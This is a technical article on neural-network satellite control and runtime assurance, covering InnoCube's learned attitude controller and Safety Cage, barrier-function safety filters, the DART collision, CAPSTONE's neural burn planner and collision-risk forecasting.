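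The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced on 28 July 2026 that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite built to a standard size. This satellite and InnoCube each carried software that monitored its neural network, but neither team reports that the software stopped a dangerous manoeuvre.

### Training in simulation

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite about three CubeSat units long. The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin developed it to test a wireless data bus and a new kind of battery, and it reached orbit in January 2025. The LeLaR project (from the German for "learning attitude control") began after the satellite's design was complete, so its neural network had to work with the sensors, wheels and 40-megahertz microcontroller already on board.

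Once per second, the software reads the sensors, estimates the attitude, runs the network and commands the wheels. The network receives 39 numbers. Most describe the satellite in the current second and the one before, including its attitude error, rotation rate, wheel speeds and the surrounding magnetic field. The inputs also include the network's last torque command, so they contain both a command and its effect. The network outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, one per wheel, and the software multiplies each by the maximum torque.

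Djebko and colleagues trained the network by trial and error in Basilisk, the simulator that the Colorado researchers used for their schedulers. The reward was highest when the satellite pointed within about 1° of the target, lower while it was still approaching, and negative when it moved away. To prepare the network for differences between the simulator and the real satellite, the team varied the simulated moments of inertia (the resistance to rotation about each axis) by up to 15 per cent and added sensor noise measured on a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber. The last round of training took a billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of control at one step per second.

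### What the real satellite changed

The team learned shortly before launch that estimates of wheel speed were unreliable between −350 and 350 revolutions per minute (rpm). It therefore trained a second part of the network to use the magnetorquers to keep the wheels near 500 rpm in either direction. The magnetorquers needed more than 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) to do this, but at first the team could run tests only during ground contacts, which lasted at most 12 minutes. So the team dropped the second part and flew only the part that controls the wheels, which then had to work in the unreliable range.

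The operators also tightened the safety limits after launch. The team had trained the original network without a limit on rotation rate, so it could have exceeded the new limit of 20° per second on a long turn. The network still completed its first manoeuvre on 30 October 2025, settling within 1° after 114 seconds. The team then retrained it with a penalty for turning faster than 10° per second. A second penalty discouraged large jumps between successive torque commands, because the network might otherwise have learned to avoid the first penalty by switching the wheels between extremes.

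In orbit, the wheels behaved in ways the simulator had not included. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, and the delay was different for each wheel. Near zero speed, one wheel did not respond for several seconds and then jumped. Another time, the measured speed jumped by 185 rpm but the satellite's attitude did not change, so the reading was wrong. The team deliberately left these faults out of later training to test whether the network could handle them. It could, but it took longer. On 8 December, the unresponsive wheel delayed one manoeuvre, which took 132 seconds.

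### Thirteen comparisons with the conventional controller

InnoCube's normal controller is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which calculates a torque from the attitude error and the rotation rate. For a small error $\theta$ about one axis, its formula reduces to:

$$\tau \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}k_p\,\theta - k_d\,\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is the rotation rate, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants that engineers chose by hand. In December 2025 the team tested both controllers on the same two lists of turns, one repeating a single turn and the other containing different turns. The first turn in each test, however, started from whatever attitude the satellite had at the time. A turn counted as settled once all three axes had stayed within 1° of the target for at least 15 seconds.

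| Test | Controller | Settled within 1° | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated turn | Neural network | 7 of 7 | 44 to 96 s |
| Repeated turn | PD controller | 3 of 7 | 66 to 74 s |
| Different turns | Neural network | 6 of 6 | 52 to 124 s |
| Different turns | PD controller | 2 of 6 | 78 and 134 s |

After settling, the network's error never exceeded 0.91° on any axis. The PD controller settled in every manoeuvre only when the team relaxed the threshold to 1.8° for the repeated turn and 2° for the different turns.

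This does not show that neural networks control satellites better than conventional methods, because nobody had tuned the PD controller for 1° accuracy. Engineers designed InnoCube's attitude control mainly for a satellite-navigation receiver whose antennas need to point only roughly away from the Earth, and even the most demanding task they planned for allows an error of 17°. Most of the PD controller's large errors were in roll, the rotation about the satellite's long axis. The published constants suggest that this is because the controller scales its roll torque down to about a fifth. An error of 1° therefore produces a command of about 0.000007 newton metres (N·m), about half the smallest torque the wheels can deliver. A better-tuned PD controller might have done as well as the network, and Djebko and colleagues present the comparison only as context.

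The simulator predicted the network's final accuracy well but underestimated how long the manoeuvres would take. The 13 manoeuvres averaged 75 seconds in orbit and 42 seconds in simulation. A safety margin based on the simulated times could therefore have been much too small.

The network completed 16 manoeuvres, including three that the team describes individually. If these are a fair sample, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 17 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

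### Attitude from gyroscopes alone

Before most manoeuvres, the software set the satellite's current attitude to a chosen value, whatever its real orientation, and commanded a turn from there. It tracked the turn by adding up the rotation rates from the gyroscopes, so the errors in these tests are relative to the chosen starting attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, and combining its Sun sensors and magnetometer did not yet give an accurate continuous attitude.

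This is a fair way to test whether a controller can follow its measurements, but it can't reveal an error in the gyroscopes. If one of them reads 0.1° per second too low and the network holds that reading at zero, the satellite turns at 0.1° per second. After a minute it is 6° off target, while the telemetry still shows perfect pointing. An error of this size is realistic. The noise model used in training, which includes a safety margin but no temperature correction, has a typical error of about 0.1° per second on the roll axis. The team had also found an error of 0.76° per second on another axis in orbit and corrected for it.

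Both a network that points a camera and a monitor that keeps the camera pointed away from the Sun need an absolute reference such as a star tracker.

### InnoCube's Safety Cage

The team based its monitor, the Safety Cage, on the ECSS machine-learning handbook, which describes a safety cage as a set of rules that cut off every path to a catastrophic state. The rules have to act in the warning states between the safe and catastrophic ones, while the system can still recover. A rule can inhibit a change, for example by refusing a command, or force one, for example by switching to a backup. ECSS traces the idea to Elektra, a railway signalling system described in 1991, in which a separate set of rules checked the commands of the main logic.

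Djebko and colleagues first analyzed how a faulty controller could harm the satellite. Their main concern was a fast spin, which could stress the flexible antennas, degrade communication and reduce power from the solar panels. At full capacity, a wheel stores enough momentum to spin InnoCube about its long axis at roughly 175° per second.

The cage inhibits this by limiting the commands. In the December tests, it allowed each wheel to change speed by no more than 100 rpm per second, about 30 per cent of its capability. The maximum speed was 700 rpm for the wheel on the long axis and 1,500 rpm for the other two. With the published inertias, a wheel that goes from rest to 700 rpm turns the satellite at about 24° per second, so the limit on wheel speed alone does not guarantee a rotation rate below 20° per second. The earlier limit of 500 rpm would have kept a satellite that starts at rest to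 about 17° per second.

The second part of the cage, a monitoring module, covers this gap. It runs in parallel with the controller, receives all the attitude system's telemetry and compares it with rules that operators can change from the ground. If a value exceeds its limit, the module turns off the active controller and puts the attitude system into an idle state in which it sends no commands to the wheels or magnetorquers. It later switches the wheels off to save power. Only operators can restart the experiment.

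The fallback is therefore to do nothing, not to return to the PD controller. This suits InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and collects more energy than it uses even while tumbling. But the idle state does not stop a spin, so a satellite with panels on only one side, or with a telescope that sunlight can damage, would need a backup controller that turns it to a safe attitude.

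ECSS warns that switching to a backup can itself take the system through unsafe states. This can happen on InnoCube, because a wheel that switches off while spinning passes its momentum to the satellite. The limits on wheel speed also restrict how much momentum the wheels can pass on.

The limits on torque and speed constrained the network on the first manoeuvre, when it operated under restrictions it had not trained with. No limit was exceeded during the flights, so the cage never intervened, and the flights provide no evidence that the monitor would have shut down a failing controller in time. The monitor also runs within the attitude control software and reads the same gyroscopes as the network, so if a gyroscope stuck at zero, the network could spin the satellite up while the monitor detected no rotation.

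The team limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes for safety and power reasons, so the lists contained only six or seven manoeuvres. This limit does not depend on any sensor. It cannot prevent a spin, but it restricts how long a faulty network can keep increasing the spin or draining the battery.

### Acting while there is still room to stop

A monitor that reacts after a reading has crossed its limit is acceptable if some margin remains beyond the limit. It is too late for a telescope that must never point near the Sun, because a satellite can't stop turning instantly. Runtime assurance has to override the controller before it breaks the limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define what this requires by distinguishing two sets of states. The constraint set $C_A$ contains every state that breaks no limit at the moment. The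 safe set $C_S$ is the part of it from which the satellite can stay within the limits for good:

$$C_S \subseteq C_A, \qquad x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \;\text{ for all } t \ge t_0$$

Here $x$ is the satellite's state, such as its angle and rotation rate. A telescope 1° from a forbidden zone and turning towards it at 5° per second is in $C_A$ but may already be outside $C_S$.

InnoCube had no forbidden Sun angle, but its published figures can show how such a limit would work. Its wheels can deliver 0.002 N·m, and its moment of inertia about one of the two short axes is 0.0428 kg·m², so the greatest deceleration is:

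$$a = \frac{0.002}{0.0428} \approx 0.0467 \text{ rad/s}^2 \approx 2.7^\circ\text{/s}^2$$

If the satellite is at an angle $\theta$ from the edge of the zone, it can stop in time only if its rate towards the zone is no more than $\sqrt{2a\theta}$. At 10°, or 0.1745 radians, this gives:

$$\omega_{\max} = \sqrt{2 \times 0.0467 \times 0.1745} \approx 0.128 \text{ rad/s} \approx 7.3^\circ\text{/s}$$

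This assumes that braking starts immediately. InnoCube's software acts once per second, so the satellite may continue at the same rate for a full cycle of length $T$ before it brakes. The distance covered in that time also has to fit within the 10°:

$$\omega T + \frac{\omega^2}{2a} = \theta$$

With $T$ = 1 second, the limit falls to 5.1° per second. The real limit would have been even lower, because the Safety Cage allowed only about 0.0006 N·m and the wheels did not always respond.

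| Available torque | Delay before braking | Highest safe rate at 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 N·m | None | 7.3°/s |
| 0.002 N·m | 1 s, one control cycle | 5.1°/s |
| 0.0006 N·m, the limit in flight | None | 4.0°/s |
| 0.0006 N·m | 1 s | 3.3°/s |
| 0.0006 N·m | 5 s, an unresponsive wheel | 1.7°/s |
| 0.0006 N·m | 20 s, the longest delay after switch-on | 0.5°/s |

An engineer relying on the wheel's data sheet would have allowed more than twice the rate that was safe with the flight settings, and about 15 times the rate that was safe just after the wheels came on. A simple protection against the longest delay is to keep the network off until each wheel has responded to a test command.

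The wheel also needs enough spare speed to absorb the rotation. Stopping a turn of 4° per second changes the wheel's speed by about 500 rpm. If the wheel is within 300 rpm of its limit in that direction, it can't stop the turn completely, however much torque it has.

### Switching to a backup or trimming the command

A monitor can use a safe set in two main ways. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor predicts where the controller's command would take the satellite during the next cycle. If the satellite would still be in the safe set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it switches to a simpler backup controller.

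Suppose InnoCube, with its full torque available, is 10° from the zone and turning towards it at 4° per second. If the network requests no torque, the satellite will be 6° away after one second and still turning at 4° per second. The braking limit at that distance is 5.7° per second, so the request is safe. If the network requests full acceleration towards the zone, the satellite will be 4.7° away after one second and turning at 6.7° per second, too fast to stop before the zone. The monitor rejects this request and brakes instead.

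The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it returns control as soon as the satellite is safe again, the network may repeat the same request, and the wheels can alternate between acceleration and braking. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met. InnoCube's cage was latched, since only operators could reset it.

Control barrier functions trim a command gradually instead of replacing it. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the turning satellite:

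$$h = 2a\theta - \omega^2, \qquad \dot{h} + k\,h \ge 0$$

The condition on the right allows $h$ to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the satellite never crosses the edge. The constant $k$ determines how early the filter starts to act. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the network's request. In this example, the acceleration $u$ towards the zone must satisfy:

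$$u \le \frac{k\,h}{2\omega} - a$$

With $k$ = 1 per second, a satellite 10° from the zone may accelerate by 2.0°/s² if it is turning at 4° per second. At 6° per second it must brake at 1.2°/s², and at 7.3° per second it must brake as hard as it can.

This guarantee is valid for a filter that updates its command continuously, but InnoCube would hold each command for a second. If the satellite accelerated at the permitted 2.0°/s² for that long, it would be 5.0° from the forbidden zone and turning at 6.0° per second. Even with full braking, it would then go 1.8° into the zone. Using a smaller $k$, running the loop faster or checking the predicted state one cycle ahead would correct this.

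Both methods also assume that the satellite starts in the safe set, that the model of its motion is accurate, and that the actuators can deliver the torque the calculation relies on. None of these assumptions is about the network, so engineers can retrain it without verifying the monitor again, provided the satellite has not changed. Shields for schedulers work on the same principle over minutes instead of seconds, and similar filters can limit how fast one spacecraft approaches another.

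The strongest practical evidence for switching comes from aircraft and involves no machine learning. The US Air Force fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic system that rolls the wings level and pulls up just before a crash becomes unavoidable. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it saved a student pilot in May 2016 who had passed out in a steep turn and was diving, and his aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Neither the LeLaR flights nor AFRL's account shows a monitor intervening in a real emergency while a neural network was in control.

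### Wrong measurements

A monitor has to allow for errors in the measured attitude. If the measurement may be off by 3°, the monitor has to treat a reading of 10° as 7°. With the flight torque and a one-second delay, this lowers the braking limit from 3.3° to 2.6° per second. The designer must also subtract any error in the measured rotation rate from this limit.

A fixed allowance for attitude error works only if the error is bounded. InnoCube's error grew with time because the software accumulated gyroscope errors, so the allowance would have to grow until it ruled out every turn. A Sun sensor would help more than a better calculation, because even a coarse one measures the angle to the Sun directly and does not share the gyroscopes' faults.

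The monitor must also detect failed measurements. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending data and that its values are plausible. The F-16 system does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, since a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can normally keep flying without the system. On a satellite, a monitor that simply stopped acting would leave the network in control with no protection, so it should switch the network off at the same time and hand over to a conventional mode that does not need the failed sensor.

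### When the limits conflict

The Sun example has only one limit, so braking is always the right response. A real satellite also has to charge its battery, keep its antenna towards the Earth and avoid overheating, and sometimes no attitude meets all of these requirements. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) tested a barrier-function filter on a simulated CubeSat with limits of this kind. The filter could break one of them, the communication limit, but its calculation penalised this so heavily that it would stop pointing the antenna at the Earth only if it could not find another solution.

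They ran 5,000 simulations of about 33 minutes each, from random starting conditions within the limits. In 98.32 per cent of the runs, the satellite broke no limit other than the one on communication. The other 84 runs failed, and in about half of them the sensor pointed too close to the Sun. Failures were more frequent when two of the wheels started near their maximum speeds, where they have less room to brake. The simulations assumed exact measurements, no outside disturbances and no controller requesting risky turns. Barrier functions can guarantee safety only if a permissible command always exists, and with several limits there may not be one.

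What the satellite loses depends on which limit is flexible. When McQuinn and colleagues repeated a run with a flexible Sun limit, the satellite kept its antenna within its limit but pointed the sensor too close to the Sun. During normal work, a satellite can usually go without its radio link until the next contact, but the link may matter more than the sensor when operators are trying to recover the satellite from a fault. The priorities should therefore change with the satellite's mode, and conventional software should set them, not the network.

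### Finishing the calculation in time

InnoCube's microcontroller needed about 38 milliseconds to run the network, which left most of each one-second cycle for other work. This time should vary little because the network performs the same arithmetic every time. Monitors vary more in how much computation they need. Comparing the rotation rate with the braking limit takes only a few operations. A barrier-function filter with several limits solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle, and the time this takes can depend on the satellite's state. Other monitors simulate the whole backup manoeuvre before they accept a command. Hobbs and colleagues note that a simple method can be preferable to an optimal one when onboard computing is limited.

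A late answer leaves the satellite less room to brake. At 5° per second, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds brings it 1° closer to the forbidden zone. Engineers therefore have to include the longest possible computing time in the delay $T$, not the average.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the filter's calculation fails. In the simulations by McQuinn and colleagues, the filter passed the controller's original command through unchanged if it could not find a solution. This is convenient for research but would be dangerous in flight, because the spacecraft would lose the filter's protection in the hardest situations. A flight system should keep a backup command ready and use it whenever the filter fails or misses its deadline.

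### AFRL's flight and its monitors in shadow mode

AFRL trained its network by reinforcement learning in simulation, tested it in a laboratory and uploaded it to a CubeSat already in orbit. According to the announcement, the network controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit without human intervention, steered it to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions. AFRL does not name the satellite or say what these conditions were. It also does not give the number of manoeuvres or the pointing errors, so its results cannot be compared with InnoCube's.

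The flight also tested two kinds of monitor. Watchdogs (not watchdog timers) detect when the network approaches a situation it has not been verified for, so that a backup system can take over. This resembles a check in the ECSS handbook that compares new inputs with the training data. AFRL does not make clear whether the watchdog is itself a learned function. If it is, it goes against the handbook's advice not to protect machine learning with more machine learning. Guardrails, a form of runtime assurance, monitor the satellite's state and the network's outputs and intervene near predefined limits. Both monitors ran in shadow mode, so neither could intervene during the flight. AFRL does not describe which other protection was active or what would have taken over if the network had failed.

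As with anomaly detectors, shadow mode can still show how often the monitors would have intervened needlessly. It can also show whether they run on the flight computer and how long they take to run. AFRL's engineers may have such records.

The records cannot show whether an intervention would have kept the satellite safe. Suppose a guardrail in shadow mode outputs a command to brake at 10° from a forbidden zone. The satellite follows the network's command instead, so from one second later, every decision in the records starts from a state that the guardrail would have avoided. The records also leave out the switch to the backup controller, the response of the wheels and any oscillation between the two controllers. If the network never approached a limit, the records contain no decision to intervene.

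A later flight could test an active guardrail at little risk by declaring a harmless patch of sky forbidden. Operators would command the network to turn the satellite through the patch, and the guardrail would have to keep the satellite from pointing there. If the guardrail failed, the satellite would only point at empty sky, and engineers could measure how far into the patch it had turned. They could repeat the test with a delayed control cycle, an error in the attitude estimate, or a wheel close to its maximum speed.

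## Propulsion and collision avoidance

A mistaken thruster burn is usually harder to undo than a turn in the wrong direction, because it changes the satellite's orbit and reversing it takes about as much propellant again. The burn can also put the satellite in the path of another object. In 2005, a NASA spacecraft used far too much propellant and then collided with the satellite it was visiting. The spacecraft carried no machine learning, but its collision avoidance failed in a way that a check on a learned function could also fail.

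### How DART hit its target

On 15 April 2005, NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, unrelated to the later asteroid mission) to approach MUBLCOM, a communications satellite launched in 1999, without help from the ground. DART followed a pre-programmed sequence and could not receive commands in flight, which its designers considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

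NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the accident to the navigation software, which predicted the spacecraft's position and speed and corrected the prediction with measurements. In simplified form, each correction was:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}})$$

Here $z$ is the measurement and $K$ is the gain, which determines how far a measurement moves the estimate. When prediction and measurement differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's data. That receiver's velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to 108 metres in three minutes. The gain was too low to correct the error, so the estimate drifted again and the software reset about every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

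DART kept firing its thrusters to correct course errors that were partly imaginary. Operators saw that it was using too much propellant but had no way to intervene.

The team knew about the error in the receiver's velocity reading, but most members did not know that the software used this reading after a reset, so nobody fixed it. The simulator modeled the receiver as error-free. Engineers had also lowered the gain shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, had not tested the change adequately. Investigators found that the original gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

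The wasted propellant alone would only have cut the mission short. DART hit MUBLCOM because it also failed to switch fully to a laser-based sensor for the final approach. This sensor at first measured only the direction to MUBLCOM. It was meant to start measuring distance once DART flew through a waypoint 200 metres behind the target, a sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so it steered accurately towards MUBLCOM without measuring its distance.

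The collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact. If DART was already closing at its final speed of 1.5 metres per second, it had about 125 metres left, and a deceleration of less than 0.01 m/s² would have stopped it. But the collision avoidance software relied on the same navigation data as the guidance software. At impact, those data showed DART 130 metres from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 metres per second.

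Nearly four minutes later, DART calculated that it was almost out of propellant and began its planned departure. This calculation was also wrong, because about 30 per cent remained. Both spacecraft survived, and MUBLCOM resumed operating after an automatic reset.

The investigators found that the team's failure analyses had considered a complete loss of navigation components but not degraded data from them. They recommended that future spacecraft of this kind use sensors completely independent of the primary navigation sensors to detect collisions.

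### Runtime assurance near another spacecraft

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes STARS, a three-year AFRL programme that trains neural networks to control several satellites for servicing missions and pairs them with runtime assurance.

Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated several 12-kilogram satellites inspecting another spacecraft. They used a barrier-function filter, the method described above for attitude control, to limit the satellites' distances and speeds. One rule lowers the permitted speed as a satellite gets closer:

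$$v_{\max} = 0.2 + 2nd$$

Speed is in metres per second, $d$ is the distance in metres, and $n$ is the orbit's angular rate, 0.001027 radians per second. The speed limit is 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.22 at 10 metres.

DART's actual approach would have broken this rule by a wide margin. But with DART's own navigation data, the filter would have calculated a limit of 0.47 metres per second at 130 metres, compared it with a speed of 0.3 metres per second, and detected no violation. Such a filter protects against a bad controller only if it has the correct distance. A simple laser rangefinder connected directly to the monitor could have exposed the error.

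Dunlap and colleagues also require each satellite to be passively safe, which means it must not drift into another spacecraft if its thrusters stop working. Their simulations check for such collisions over the next 500 seconds. A satellite in safe mode may drift for hours or days, so a real mission would have to check a much longer period.

Propellant is harder to protect with the same filter. Dunlap and colleagues set a limit of 20 metres per second on total speed change, but leave it out of the filter's safe set because a filter that is not allowed to fire the thrusters cannot brake. A mission could instead stop accepting the network's requests while enough propellant remains to brake and leave.

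When one filter calculated the commands for all the inspecting satellites together, it kept them safe in every random simulation. Separate filters on each satellite sometimes failed to do so. The limit on the relative speed of two satellites assumes that both will brake. If only one does, they need twice the distance to stop.

### CAPSTONE's neural manoeuvre planner

CAPSTONE, the small lunar satellite that ran the SigmaZero anomaly classifier, also tested a neural network that plans burns. The satellite has to correct its long, narrow orbit up to once per revolution. *Simulated Onboard Autonomous Maneuver Design for Lunar IceCube and Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter* (Popplewell, Ré and Hanf, 2025) reports that planning a manoeuvre on the ground usually takes several days and can take more than a week. The navigation data used in the plan are old by the time the spacecraft carries it out.

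The NNEP planner is trained on solutions from a conventional planner. Ground computers take the planned orbit, add random errors in position and velocity, and calculate the burn that would correct each case. For CAPSTONE, the burn has to produce the right velocity and timing as the satellite passes the Moon six and a half revolutions later. After training on tens of thousands of these examples, the network can estimate the burn directly from the satellite's current position and velocity. The networks for two simulated missions were small, with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each.

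In a simulated replay of the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's manoeuvres, the simulated spacecraft was within 2 kilometres of the real one's position an hour after each pair of burns. On a simulated flight of Lunar IceCube, a small satellite with an electric engine, the network used an average of 0.111 kilograms of propellant, while the optimised path needed about 0.085 kilograms. The team had not finished tuning the network when NASA lost the real Lunar IceCube.

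After each navigation update, a conventional program called the Safety Check simulates the network's planned manoeuvres to the end of the transfer or mission and compares the results with fixed limits, such as a minimum altitude. If the plan fails, the planner goes into standby and sends the ground a message. On a long transfer, the spacecraft can then coast while operators investigate, but in a low lunar orbit it may have to climb to avoid hitting the surface.

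*Neural Network Safety Check* (2024), a patent application for this type of check, adds limits on attitude, approach distance and propellant use. It also allows the spacecraft to try a smaller network that is less accurate but more robust. The check could catch a bad calculation by the network, but neither it nor the smaller network would help if the navigation estimate were wrong, because the check and both networks start from the same estimate. DART's collision avoidance had the same weakness.

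Advanced Space reported two tests in orbit in August 2024. The first failed because of an incorrect file path, and the software handled the error safely. In the second, the network designed a manoeuvre and the Safety Check validated it. Popplewell and colleagues had planned to begin with navigation data generated on the ground, to avoid the risk of interacting with other onboard systems.

No published account reports that CAPSTONE carried out the network's manoeuvre, so as far as the record shows, the network's output remained a request. Gardner, Cheetham and colleagues (2024), in *CAPSTONE*, call NNEP a technology for planning and executing manoeuvres, but the onboard test they describe covers only designing them. One approved manoeuvre also gives no measure of how often the Safety Check would reject a dangerous one. Advanced Space expected to test the planner together with its navigation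 and anomaly software later in 2024. According to NASA's *What is CAPSTONE?*, the agency's work on the satellite was due to end in June 2026, although the satellite would continue as a test platform.

NASA tested a conventional planner on the same satellite in March 2026. Pritchett, De Vries and colleagues report in *Navigation and Maneuver Planning Results from the autoNGC CAPSTONE Flight Test* that it calculated four manoeuvres on board, which engineers verified on the ground. The navigation estimate behind the earliest plan was wrong by 81.9 kilometres in position and 107 centimetres per second in velocity. By the last plan, the errors had fallen to 24.7 kilometres and 5.3 centimetres per second. Ground planners required an uncertainty of no more than 10 kilometres and 10 centimetres per second. Even a faultless planner can still produce a poor burn from an estimate like the earliest one,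 so a check should test the quality of the estimate before it tests the plan.

### What a burn check should recompute

An independent check has to recalculate the consequences of a proposed burn using as few inputs as possible from the software that proposed it.

| What to check | Calculation | Separate source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit | Where the satellite will be with and without the burn | Recent ground tracking or a second navigation receiver |
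| Size and direction | Thrust, duration and mass, combined with the satellite's attitude | Star tracker before the burn, accelerometer during it |
| Propellant | Use in this burn, today and since launch | Tank pressure and temperature |
| Permitted times | Whether the whole burn fits into an approved window | A list that operators have uploaded |
| Conjunctions | Close approaches along the new path | Recent predictions for other objects |

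Checking the plan does not guarantee that the thruster will follow it. A 1-newton thruster changes the speed of a 12-kilogram satellite by 1 centimetre per second in 0.12 seconds. If the valve stays open one second too long, the total change is more than 9 centimetres per second. A hardware timer should therefore close a second valve when the approved time is up.

The propellant limit has to apply to the total used across many burns. A planner that requests a burn of 2 centimetres per second every ten minutes could use up a budget of 20 metres per second in a week, even though each burn looks harmless. Repeated small corrections also wasted DART's propellant.

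The check for conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches between two objects in orbit, matters even for the smallest burns. For a nearly circular orbit, the standard equations of relative motion that Dunlap and colleagues use give the effect of a burn along the direction of travel:

$$\Delta y(t) = \frac{4\sin nt - 3nt}{n}\,\Delta v \approx -3\,\Delta v\,t$$

$\Delta v$ is the change in speed, $t$ is the time since the burn, and $\Delta y$ is how far the satellite has moved ahead of its original position. The minus sign means that a forward burn eventually puts the satellite behind. It raises the orbit, so each revolution takes longer. For a burn of 1 centimetre per second and 12 hours:

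$$3 \times 0.01 \times 43{,}200 = 1{,}296 \text{ m} \approx 1.3 \text{ km}$$

The sine term changes this by at most 39 metres. Suppose a piece of debris will cross the orbit a safe 1.3 kilometres behind the satellite. An unnecessary forward burn of 1 centimetre per second 12 hours earlier could put the satellite in its path. An error of the same size in the estimated velocity shifts the predicted position by about the same distance, so even a correct burn can leave the satellite somewhere unexpected.

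### From tracking data to a collision probability

Operators learn about most conjunctions from messages that the US military compiles from its tracking of objects in orbit. Each message gives the time of closest approach, the predicted positions and velocities of both objects, and a covariance matrix for each object, which describes how uncertain the prediction is in every direction and how the errors are related. According to *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020), about three messages a day typically arrive during the week before a conjunction. The uncertainty usually shrinks with each update.

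To calculate the probability of a collision, software combines the two uncertainties and works out how likely it is that the objects will pass within the sum of their radii, $R$. If the combined uncertainty is the same in both directions across the line of approach and much larger than $R$, a simple approximation is:

$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the predicted miss distance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The table uses a combined radius of 5 metres and a predicted miss of 500 metres.

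| Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Collision probability | Above $10^{-5}$ | Above $3\times10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | $5.0\times10^{-7}$ | No | Yes |
| 1 km | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | Yes | Yes |
| 350 m | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ | Yes | Yes |
| 200 m | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ | Yes | Yes |
| 100 m | $4.7\times10^{-9}$ | No | No |

The probability is low in the last row because the tracking is good and the objects will almost certainly miss, but it is low in the first row because the objects' future positions are poorly known. A collision check that uses only the probability can therefore classify a poorly tracked encounter as safe. Understating the uncertainty is even more dangerous. If the real uncertainty is 350 metres but an operator reports 100, the calculated probability is almost 8,000 times too low.

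Many operators move a satellite if the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. ESA's missions in low orbit use thresholds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and its staff start watching an event at about a tenth of the threshold. If the risk stays high, the debris specialists discuss a manoeuvre with the flight dynamics and control teams. ESA plans these manoeuvres at least two days before the closest approach. Operators need to screen the chosen burn against other objects, and should then share the new trajectory so that others do not plan around the old one.

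### ESA's competition to forecast the risk

If software could predict how the collision risk will develop, operators could avoid many unnecessary burns. ESA tested such predictions in a public competition that began in October 2019. The database covered 15,321 conjunctions, of which only 131 had a final risk of at least 1 in 100,000. For each conjunction, competitors saw the warning messages issued at least two days before the closest approach and had to predict the risk in the last message.

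The score divided the error in the predicted risk by $F_2$, a measure of how well the predictions separated events above and below one in a million:

$$L = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{HR}}}{F_2}$$

A lower score is better. $\text{MSE}_{\text{HR}}$ is the mean squared error for the high-risk events, measured in powers of ten. $F_2$ gives missed events more weight than false alarms, while ESA's engineers chose the opposite weighting for anomaly detection.

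| Method | Score $L$ | Error | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Repeat the latest known risk | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| First place, hand-set rules | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| Third place, neural network | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |

Only 12 of 97 teams beat the baseline of repeating the latest known risk. The winners tried several machine-learning methods, which scored between 0.83 and 1.0, then switched to rules they set by hand, such as raising every risk slightly below the one-in-a-million threshold. These rules were slightly worse than the baseline at separating high from low risks, but won because they predicted the size of the high risks better. On the training data, their overall score was worse than the baseline's. Uriot and colleagues report that the team had also used trial and error on the test set to identify high-risk events.

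The neural network in third place beat the baseline on both measures, and models trained on more recent data may do better. But the test included only 150 high-risk events, and ESA had removed the messages that preceded any manoeuvre, so the most dangerous conjunctions were under-represented. A forecast with this record could help operators decide which events to examine first, but it should not cancel a manoeuvre that the current risk warrants.

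### Starlink's automatic avoidance

SpaceX's Starlink satellites use an onboard system to avoid collisions, and the company's reports to the US Federal Communications Commission describe no learned function in it. SpaceX (2026) says its satellites now normally manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times stricter than the usual 1 in 10,000. They also apply criteria based on miss distance.

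| Six months | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two counts come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and the third from Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The latest count is 65,137 manoeuvres by first-generation satellites and 142,015 by second-generation ones, or about 36 and 46 per satellite per year. The totals are a poor measure of danger because they also depend on the size of the fleet and on the risk threshold for manoeuvring, which SpaceX has tightened. At a threshold of 3 in 10 million, nearly all of these satellites would have avoided a collision even if they had not manoeuvred.

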